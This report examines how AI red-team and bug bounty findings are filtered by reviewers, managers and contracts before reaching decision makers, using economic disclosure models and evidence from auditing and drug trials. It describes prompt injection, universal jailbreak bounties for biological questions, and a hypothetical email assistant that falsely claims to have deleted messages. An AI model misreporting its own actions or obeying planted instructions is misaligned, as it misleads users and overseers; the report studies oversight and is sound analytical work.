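# How AI red-team and bug bounty findings are filtered before they reach decision makers

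## How a finding travels from tester to decision maker

AI developers and governments invite outsiders to look for flaws in AI systems, and what the outsiders report can change what a company releases or what a government requires. A finding is a documented claim, with evidence, that a system behaves in a harmful, insecure or undisclosed way. Few findings go straight from the tester to someone who can act on them. Reviewers, contest organisers, lawyers and managers handle them first, and each can pass a finding on, reword it or drop it. Much of this is ordinary quality control, but it is harder to tell whether these people drop unwelcome findings more often than welcome ones of the same quality.

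The same roles recur wherever outsiders test AI. The sponsor is the company or agency that pays for a test, hosts it or grants access to the system. The decision maker is a person or body able to act on a finding, such as a launch committee, board, regulator or legislature. An intermediary is anyone who handles the finding between the tester and the decision maker.

### Four channels

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. OpenAI has used outside experts for this since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), internal teams generally make the first choice of areas to test. The outside experts then probe the model and write up each finding, usually with the prompt, the response, a category and a risk rating. Teams at the company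 then work out whether any existing policy covers the behaviour, acting as intermediaries between the testers and whoever approves the launch. The practice is young, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that researchers worry some of it is for show, since it has no agreed scope or criteria.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four stages: a researcher submits a report, reviewers check it, the vendor fixes the flaws they confirm, and the researcher collects a reward. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety and abuse risks that do not count as security holes (OpenAI, 2026). Bugcrowd, a commercial platform, hosts it, but OpenAI's own safety and security bounty teams sort the reports, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down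 on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI therefore both sponsors the bounty and employs the main intermediaries. The decision makers are usually the people who can change the product.

In a public contest, ordinary people attack a model under set conditions. *Reality Check* (2025) presents these contests as a way to complement expert testing and cover a wider range of risks. Companies lend the models, and a public agency sometimes hosts the contest. The organisers grade the entries and write the report, so legislators depend on them to learn what happened.

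Contracted expert review gives a specialist organisation deeper access under a negotiated agreement. Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, in October 2026, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who would work inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no fee for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI is still the sponsor because it supplies computing power, devices and desks. The OpenAI staff who check the report before release are intermediaries, and the decision makers include a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*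 (2026) that such reviews typically happen because a company opts in or pays, and that the company controls the terms either way. Illinois has begun to change this with a July 2026 law that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

### One finding, followed through

Suppose a tester is examining an assistant that manages users' email, three weeks before its launch. She asks it sixty times to delete a message from a folder it has no permission to change. In fourteen trials, the assistant replies that the message is gone when it is still there. She saves the transcripts, so the finding is well documented. It is also unwelcome, because the company is about to advertise the assistant as dependable.

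A finding must first fall within the scope, which is the list of flaws, products, dates or questions that the sponsor agrees to consider. If the rules cover only stolen data and unauthorised actions, a false report of success is out of scope. A tester who reads the rules may never send it in, so nobody judges the evidence and no rejection is recorded. Scope can be very narrow. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed a red-teamer at a social media platform whose group divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those. Another interviewee received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government-developed chatbot would repeat any. Neither list would cover the email finding. Contracted reviewers also work within a scope. In September 2026, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wants outside assessors to work to,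 as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

If the finding is in scope, it goes to triage, where reviewers mark reports as accepted, rejected, duplicate or deferred and rank them by severity. Some grounds for rejection are close to matters of fact. Zheng and colleagues catalogued the reasons reviewers gave on the bounty platform HackerOne, which included that nobody could reproduce the report or that it repeated an earlier one. Other rejections require judgement, such as deciding that a valid finding has too little impact to act on, or that the behaviour is a design trade-off the vendor accepts. A reviewer could honestly file the email finding as low impact, but the record would look the same if the reviewer simply wanted to dismiss it.

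The tester disagrees and wants to take her transcripts to a regulator, but her contract may not allow it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse) that would work on all five of its biological safety questions. A non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, response, finding and message in that programme. Biology gives an obvious reason for secrecy, but terms like these also stop testers from taking a rejected finding elsewhere, so a mistake at triage becomes final. Restrictions can also prevent findings from being made at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive terms could stop evaluators from pursuing something unexpected, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that assessors who hope to see the next model may feel pressure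 to avoid findings that could lose them access.

A finding can lose important detail even when triage goes well. A manager condensing thirty findings into one page for the launch committee might reduce fourteen false confirmations in sixty trials to "occasional inaccuracies in status messages". Nobody on the committee could learn from that line that a user may believe a compromising message is gone. A count of dropped findings would not include this loss, because the finding did reach the committee in some form.

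Regulators, legislators and customers mostly depend on what the company releases, above all the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to summarise its safety tests. Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might choose to disclose about red-teaming, including selected examples that influenced decisions. A finding dropped at triage influenced no decisions, so it is unlikely to appear there. In a contracted review, the agreement may also limit what is published. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI may ask for material to be removed before publication, and that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

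The last step is the decision itself. Under Anthropic's policy as of late 2025, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide on deployment. Before going ahead, they share that decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the internal report on the model's capabilities and any outside feedback. If a committee reads the full email finding and launches anyway, it may have chosen badly, but the finding wasn't filtered, because filtering concerns what information reaches decision makers.

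### The counterfactual test

Filtering is selective when an intermediary drops a finding that they would have passed on if it had been equally well supported but welcome to the sponsor. Suppose sixty equally careful trials had shown the assistant admitting every failure. If the manager would have put that result on the page with its numbers, then she filtered selectively when she reduced the real result to "occasional inaccuracies". The filtering was not selective if she would have cut either result to half a line.

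Researchers can't observe how the same person would have responded to the opposite news, so they compare matched pairs. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, scientists graded the reviews that their own papers had received. Reviews recommending acceptance scored 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than reviews recommending rejection, and the preference persisted in matched pairs. The grades had no effect on the reviewers or on the fate of the papers, so the scientists had nothing to gain by grading dishonestly. This suggests that AI test findings can be filtered selectively without bad faith, because a reviewer may sincerely see weaker evidence in a report that brings bad news.

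For bug bounties, the nearest equivalent is a study by Zheng and colleagues, who found 259 pairs of reports with closely similar text and different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation on the platform got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%; in the rest, their reputations were equal. The method would suit a study of selective filtering, but this study measured the reporter's reputation, not how welcome the finding was. The two reports in a pair can also concern different companies. In one pair, two people reported the same clickjacking flaw, which lets an attacker trick users into clicking on hidden parts of a page. One vendor fixed it. The other, the Kubernetes software project, replied that no sensitive action was at stake, which may have been true of its site.

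Intermediaries can legitimately drop a finding because its evidence is weak, provided they apply that standard evenly. At curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, about 15–16% of security reports describe confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a good rate by the project's recent standards. A programme can therefore reject about five reports in six without bias.

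The other reason for withholding parts of a finding is dangerous detail. Ahmad and colleagues point out that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. That justifies cutting the instructions from the public version, but not hiding their existence from a board. In the OpenAI pilot, for example, Transluce will give the board committee its complete, unredacted findings. Anthropic also cites commercial sensitivity as a reason for not publishing everything, and gives information about computing and training as examples. The reason is plausible for information of that kind, but applied more broadly it would cover almost any unwelcome finding, since most of them are bad for business.

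### How small differences add up

A small bias at each step can produce a large one overall. In a hypothetical example, testers report 100 findings of equal quality, 60 welcome and 40 unwelcome. If intermediaries at each of four steps pass on 90% of the welcome findings they receive and 70% of the unwelcome ones, about 39 welcome and 10 unwelcome findings remain, and the unwelcome share falls from 40% to about 20%.

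| | Welcome | Unwelcome | Unwelcome share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After step 1 | 54 | 28 | 34% |
| After step 2 | 48.6 | 19.6 | 29% |
| After step 3 | 43.7 | 13.7 | 24% |
| After step 4 | 39.4 | 9.6 | 20% |

The last row is 60 × 0.9⁴ welcome findings and 40 × 0.7⁴ unwelcome ones. Each step multiplies the ratio of unwelcome to welcome findings by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and four steps multiply it by about 0.37. Someone who audited a single step would see most unwelcome findings get through and their share of all findings fall by four to six percentage points. The decision maker reads about 49 findings, of which about one in five is unwelcome, compared with two in five of those the testers submitted.

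In a real case from medicine, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) followed 105 antidepressant trials in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*. They could count the trials that were never published because drug companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had judged 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, compared with 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were published as positive, because their reports left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main measure for a secondary one. Most of the remaining 15 softened the result in their wording. In the end, only 4 of the 77 published trials (5%) plainly stated that the drug had done no better than placebo, although the agency had judged about half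 of all the trials negative or questionable. Unfavourable results had been omitted, relabelled or softened, and each of these has a counterpart in the journey of the email finding. The bias was not inevitable, since all 25 trials completed in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones. De Vries and colleagues think growing pressure to register trials may explain this.

### The missing denominator

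Nobody has done the same for AI findings at this scale, mainly because the total number of findings submitted is unknown. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, but we can't tell from that figure how many reports the company received.

Collections of public reports do not solve the problem, because sponsors and testers rarely publish rejected reports. Zheng and colleagues gathered 9,942 disclosed reports from HackerOne, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542, or 86%, compared with 15–16% at curl. One project cannot represent a whole platform, but a gap that wide suggests that most rejected reports never become public. No count includes the findings that testers held back because of the scope rules.

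Even a full count would not show the quality of the rejected reports. If the 40 unwelcome findings in the table had weaker support than the 60 welcome ones, honest reviewers could have produced the same figures. To check, an outsider would need to grade the evidence in the rejected reports without knowing they had been rejected. Secret contracts add to the difficulty. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which compares evaluation projects using public documents, had to judge independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret. It uses "not documented" to mean unreported, not absent. Similarly, one cannot infer suppression from a missing denominator or fairness from a lack of public complaints.

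### Unwelcome to whom?

People at the same sponsor can have different interests in a finding. The head of the email company may badly want to know about the false confirmations before customers discover them, while the product manager who promised a launch date has reason to soften the news. Anyone applying the counterfactual test therefore has to ask what the person handling the finding at each step wanted to hear.

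The best evidence on this comes from Ren and colleagues' interviews with 17 people working in or close to red-teaming in China. One recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise the boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another had helped break into a weather-prediction system and generate false disaster warnings. Leaders first saw promotional value in the warnings, then grew furious and ordered the team to stop. In both accounts the pressure came from above, so the problem is not only that staff shield willing leaders from bad news. It is unclear how high up the pressure began, since a tester's boss may have a boss who would have wanted the result. The accounts are also one side's recollections, from a small group recruited partly through personal contacts, and they don't show how common such pressure is.

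Some sponsors give testers a way to bypass the middle layers. In the OpenAI pilot, Transluce first takes a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at the company, and can then escalate it to executives and the board committee. If that fails, it can raise its concerns directly with the committee.

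## Why an intermediary might hold back bad news

A manager who cuts an unwelcome finding to half a line may be protecting the company's image, her own standing with her boss or a contract she hopes to renew. Economists have modelled each of these motives. The earliest models predict that a company that wants to look good will publish even its bad results, and much of the later work explains why companies often don't.

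### When outsiders know the evidence exists

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist could profit by keeping quiet about a poor product. His example is a seller of apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and buyers know that he knows. He can't lie about the number, but he can leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they infer that an unlabelled box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does better to state the exact number, even when it is bad news.

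Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows the steps with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 revealed their grades, people would assume that a silent student had about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then prefer to reveal their grades, which would lower the average among the silent to 2.45, and so on until only students with a 2.0 stayed silent. Similarly, if customers knew that the email company had tested its assistant for false confirmations, they would take its silence to mean that the assistant failed every time, so the company would rather disclose that it failed fourteen times in sixty.

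The argument applies only to claims that a buyer can easily check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which nobody can verify because "best" has no precise meaning. A company's claim that its assistant is dependable has the same problem. Grossman thought sellers could offer warranties in such cases. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so they should distrust a maker who offers less than a full warranty.

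Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. Milgrom noted that the result requires the buyer to be able to check both what the salesman reports and his claim to have reported everything, an assumption that rarely holds in practice. For AI findings, checking the claim of completeness would require the missing denominator.

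Even when an audience knows how many findings there are, it may not learn how serious the worst ones are if it has time for only a few. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a manager who strongly wants to launch has thirty findings and room to report five, so she picks the five mildest. A committee that knows there were thirty can work out that the other twenty-five are at least as serious as the worst of the five, but not whether one of them should stop the launch. Useful findings can also get lost among a large number of reports when nobody has a motive to hide them.

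### When outsiders are unsure

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price but not the company's future earnings. According to Smith, the explanation now associated with the paper is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

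A small example shows how much this uncertainty protects a sponsor with bad results. Suppose an AI system's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With probability p, the sponsor has conclusive evidence of the number, and otherwise it has none. If it has the evidence, it can publish the true number or stay silent. It wants outsiders to think the system is as safe as possible, so it publishes any number higher than the one they would infer from silence, t, and withholds any number below t.

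Outsiders who hear nothing must weigh two possibilities. With probability 1 − p the sponsor has no evidence, and the system's average safety is then 1/2. With probability pt the sponsor has a result below t, and those results average t/2. The expected safety given silence is therefore

[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A sponsor whose result is exactly t gains nothing by publishing and nothing by staying silent, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

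pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If p is 0.75, the square root of 1 − p is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. If p is 0.99, the square root is 0.1 and the threshold falls to 0.1/1.1, or 1/11.

| Chance that the sponsor holds evidence | Results it withholds | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
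| 50% | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When the sponsor is more likely to be informed, it hides fewer results, but any remaining silence is more suspicious. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the more general point that, for a given threshold, silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed.

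At p = 0.75, outsiders in this model treat every silent sponsor's system as having a safety of 1/3, which is correct on average. This estimate is too high for a system whose sponsor is withholding a result of 0.1, and too low for systems whose sponsors have no evidence, which average 0.5. A regulator deciding about one system can't tell which kind of sponsor it is dealing with. The withholding is also selective, since the sponsor would have published an equally conclusive result above the threshold.

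Test results are harder to withhold if the public knows about the test. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) supports this with a model in which investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the worse the news must be for the firm to stay silent. A sponsor that announces a test in advance, with its questions and completion date, will find it much harder to pretend it never tested. The announcement does less to prevent individual findings from being withheld, because outsiders may know that a review took place without knowing how many problems it found.

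Public knowledge that a test took place also does less to force disclosure when publishing the result is costly. In a second family of models that Smith covers, everyone knows the sponsor has the evidence, but publishing it carries a fixed cost c. The sponsor then publishes only if the result exceeds what outsiders assume from silence by at least c. If safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the sponsor withholds results below a threshold t, outsiders assume t/2 when they see nothing. The threshold is therefore where t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. A cost equivalent to 0.1 on the safety scale would keep every result below 0.2 unpublished, even if everyone knew about the test. Legal risk is one such cost. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that companies publish capability results to help sell their models, whereas reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits.

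The index found that only 4 of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. From that count alone, readers can't tell which of the other nine tested but didn't report the results and which never tested. In Dye's model, this uncertainty lets a sponsor withhold bad news. Companies could reduce it by promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers in late 2025 on whether their safety frameworks made such a promise, and all of them got zero. Perhaps outsiders don't yet penalise silence enough to make the promise worthwhile, or the companies think its drawbacks are too great.

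These models probably exaggerate how much companies hide. Smith notes that managers disclose bad earnings news more often than the theory can explain. These managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. A developer that expects to release many AI models has similar reasons to be open about each one.

### Pleasing the person who judges the work

So far this report has treated the sponsor as a single actor that knows its own evidence. In a real company, employees first decide whether to pass the evidence on to decision makers, and they may care more about their boss's opinion of them than about the company's image.

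In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) explains why employees might tell a supervisor what he already believes. A firm wants to reward people for working hard, but often it can judge their work only subjectively. A supervisor who doesn't know the right answer will tend to compare an employee's report with his own impression and reward agreement. An employee who can guess that impression then gains by moving her report towards it.

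Suppose a reviewer rates flaws from 0 to 10, and the transcripts of the email assistant's false confirmations persuade her that this one is an 8. She has heard the launch manager call it cosmetic and expects him to rate it 3. If her bonus depends only on how closely her rating matches his, her best answer is 3. He will take it as independent confirmation, although it only repeats his own opinion. If she had no idea what he thought, the evidence would be her best guide to his rating as well as to the truth, and she would have no reason to change her rating. Ren and colleagues' interviewee had the information a yes-man needs, because the boss had hinted that the defenders should win.

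Yes-men tend to report whatever their supervisor believes, which isn't always good news. A reviewer could inflate severity ratings for a manager who is convinced that the assistant is dangerous. Yes-man behaviour leads staff to hold back bad news only when they think their boss expects or wants a clean result, as they often will shortly before a launch.

Prendergast's analysis suggests that a firm may do better to drop performance pay to keep its employees honest, even if they may then work less hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can avoid this trade-off by rewarding both effort and truthful reporting. A company that handles AI findings could also take a simpler precaution by collecting the reviewer's severity rating before the launch manager gives an opinion.

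Triagers face the same pressure if a sponsor judges them by how often it agrees with their ratings. A triager who has seen a sponsor downgrade ten reports about false statements has a reason to give the eleventh a low rating.

An outside evaluator may hold back bad news because the sponsor can decline to hire it again, even though it has no boss there. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that reviewers who want to keep large clients may judge them too leniently. This pressure may be stronger for smaller firms, because one client can make up much of their income. A reviewer that also sells the company consulting or model evaluations has a further conflict of interest.

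An evaluator has a financial reason to soften a report when the future income it expects to lose by being honest exceeds the expected penalty for being caught. For example, if an evaluator's future contracts with a developer are worth $1 million and a harsh report would lower the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points, honesty costs it $200,000 on average. If the softening has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to outweigh that loss. The penalty could include a ruined reputation, so an evaluator with many other clients may find honesty more profitable. An evaluator might also resign quietly if its contract allows, but outsiders would then learn very little.

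*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the audited company, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. These measures make the conflict easier to see and sometimes reduce it, but it remains as long as the company under review chooses its next reviewer.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best causal evidence on the effects of removing that conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit, and most paid a private firm to do it. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports. But plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant there,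 cost roughly 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. At those plants:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
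- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of these plants, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

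Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors recorded 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% for the engineers. Very low readings were also missing from the audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample, so auditors probably falsified some reports to save money as well as to please the client.

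Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant covered by the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the change. Some distortion remained at plants covered by the new rules, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

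Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. With only spot checks, a plant could still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and assigning auditors at random would do little on its own if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

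### Drug companies and their trials

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship, though most of it is observational. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

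Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 in every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 76 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often, as one would expect if authors softened bad news in their conclusions.

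Standard checks on study methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can run a sound trial and still bias the evidence by choosing a weak comparison treatment or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. An AI developer could likewise pay for rigorous tests that address the wrong questions.

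Cochrane's site still has the 2017 version, which covers papers only up to 2015. Later work is consistent with it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results favouring the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. An obvious weakness of such comparisons is that companies may choose to fund trials of their more promising drugs.

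*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with much of that problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its maker paid for the trial. In one example that ScienceBlog reported, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of three with other funding. Those numbers are small, but the wider analysis started from 509 trials. Oostrom found that publication bias was an important part of the explanation. The paper also found that registering trials in advance may help, which fits the lesson from Dye's model about publicly known tests.

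### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors measured a quantity with a true value, so an engineer could resample the same chimney and show that the first number was wrong. Part of an AI finding can be checked the same way. Anyone with access to the email assistant can ask it sixty more times to delete the message and count the false confirmations. Honest results will vary, so ten failures instead of fourteen would not prove the original report wrong, but none in several hundred trials of the same version would be hard to reconcile with it.

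Severity has no such independent measure. Two careful reviewers can agree that the assistant gave fourteen false confirmations and still disagree about whether that should delay a launch. One may be thinking of a user who wants to tidy a folder, the other of a user who needs to remove a compromising message. A single low rating is therefore weak evidence of filtering. A sponsor could learn more by sending a random fifth of all reports, including rejected ones, to second reviewers who don't know the first verdict or which result the company hoped for. Differences in both directions would probably reflect ordinary disagreement, but if the first reviewers gave consistently lower ratings only to unwelcome findings, that would look much more like selective filtering.

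Another reason for caution with the drug figures is that red-teamers look for harm, and the Cochrane review has little evidence on how sponsorship affects reports of harm. Its estimate of 1.37 for that effect draws on only four papers and has a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could lie in either direction. The well-supported figure of 1.27 concerns whether a product works, which is closer to a capability benchmark than to a safety finding. These figures don't justify assuming that AI companies soften red-team reports by a similar amount.

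The Gujarat reform also relied on a regulator that could make plants accept an auditor they had not chosen. No one has that power in a voluntary AI review. A central fund could pay the evaluators, but a developer that disliked a report could still refuse them access to its next model. The fund would also need enough qualified evaluators to choose from. The Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year.

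The sponsor's own interests may matter most. A plant owner in Gujarat could measure his own emissions, so he gained little from an honest audit and risked a fine. An AI developer, like the head of the email company, may want the bad news because it often doesn't know about a flaw until a tester finds it. In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Block (2001) argues that companies run by yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the serious problem lies in government, where that financial pressure is weak or absent. He is right that companies lose money by fooling themselves, but the losses may come years after the manager who softened the news has left, and some of the harm from an AI system falls on people who never bought it.

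A developer may be glad to learn of a flaw privately but fear its publication. Selective filtering is probably rare for flaws that engineers can fix quietly within a week, and more common for those that would delay a launch, support a lawsuit or contradict an advertisement.

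## What bug bounty rules exclude

Most public bug bounties for AI systems pay for flaws that an attacker can exploit and engineers can fix one at a time. They usually exclude jailbreaks, false statements and harmful advice. The sponsor sets this scope before any report arrives. Reviewers can then reject a report for being out of scope, and testers who know what the sponsor pays for may never look for anything else.

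Rewards seem to influence what testers look for. In April 2025, Google held an invitation-only event in Tokyo for finding flaws in its AI products. It received more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Six months later, *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) put Google's total payments for AI flaws at over $430,000. If the two figures count the same kind of payment, the Tokyo event accounted for most of the total. Microsoft's bounty payments rose from $17 million to more than $20 million in a year, and the number of researchers it paid rose from 344 to 562. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of the increase to a policy called "In Scope By Default", which extended rewards to research that older programmes had left out. Neither case shows how much scope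 alone mattered, since Google chose whom to invite and bounty hunting may have been growing anyway.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, covered security flaws. It excluded the content of model responses unless they had a verifiable effect on security, as TechTarget reported. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 accepts three further kinds of report:

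- Harm from agents, which are products that act on a user's behalf. The main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and then obeys. OpenAI also accepts other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material.
- Leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason.
- Ways around account and platform controls, such as evading a ban or getting past checks for automated use.

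OpenAI requires prompt injection attacks to work at least half the time. This screens out flukes and makes repairs easier to check. If a flaw appears in half of all runs, a failed repair would pass five runs by luck only about 3% of the time. If the flaw appears in one run in twenty, engineers need 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. But 59 automated runs are usually inexpensive, and a less reliable attack can still be dangerous. An attack that works 20% of the time would hijack about 200 users' agents if 1,000 of them read the page containing it.

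*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the reliability threshold is far too high. It quotes programme rules that allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show the result was not a fluke. A tester whose attack works 20% of the time therefore can't be sure it qualifies, and may not bother to write it up.

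OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme. Its examples are mild, such as getting a model to use rude language or give information that a search engine would easily find. A more serious jailbreak might qualify under a clause that lets OpenAI consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that only retraining could fix would fail the second condition, however much harm it did. ITPro quotes OpenAI's explanation that the programme rewards "bug fixes" and cannot reward requests for "general product improvements".

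The email assistant's false confirmations would be a borderline case. They could do material harm, but they occurred in only 23% of trials and involved no attacker. ITPro reports that a flaw qualifies only if an attacker can abuse it. But the forum essay says the cases OpenAI rewards include agents that mislead the user about their own actions.

OpenAI's safety and security teams can move a report from one programme to the other, depending on its scope and which team is responsible for the problem. A transfer can save a report filed in the wrong programme, but it can also change the reward. The safety programme paid up to $7,500 at its launch, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its security rewards, and an exceptional finding can now earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses, as Pogorelec (2026)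 reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The higher security rewards give testers a reason to look for security problems instead of safety problems.

According to the forum essay, the safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and its recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The essay gives robust products as the most likely explanation for the low number, but also suggests that too few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may apply its rules strictly to save money. The number of rejected reports would help show which explanation is right, but OpenAI does not publish it.

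### Private bounties for biological risks

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks, but only in private programmes. For its GPT-5.5 bounty, it took applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026 and also invited biology red-teamers it had already vetted. The $25,000 prize was for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Testers could attack the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. Only the first person to succeed would earn the full prize, though OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) had similar terms but used ten questions, and offered $10,000 to the first team to get them all answered using several prompts.

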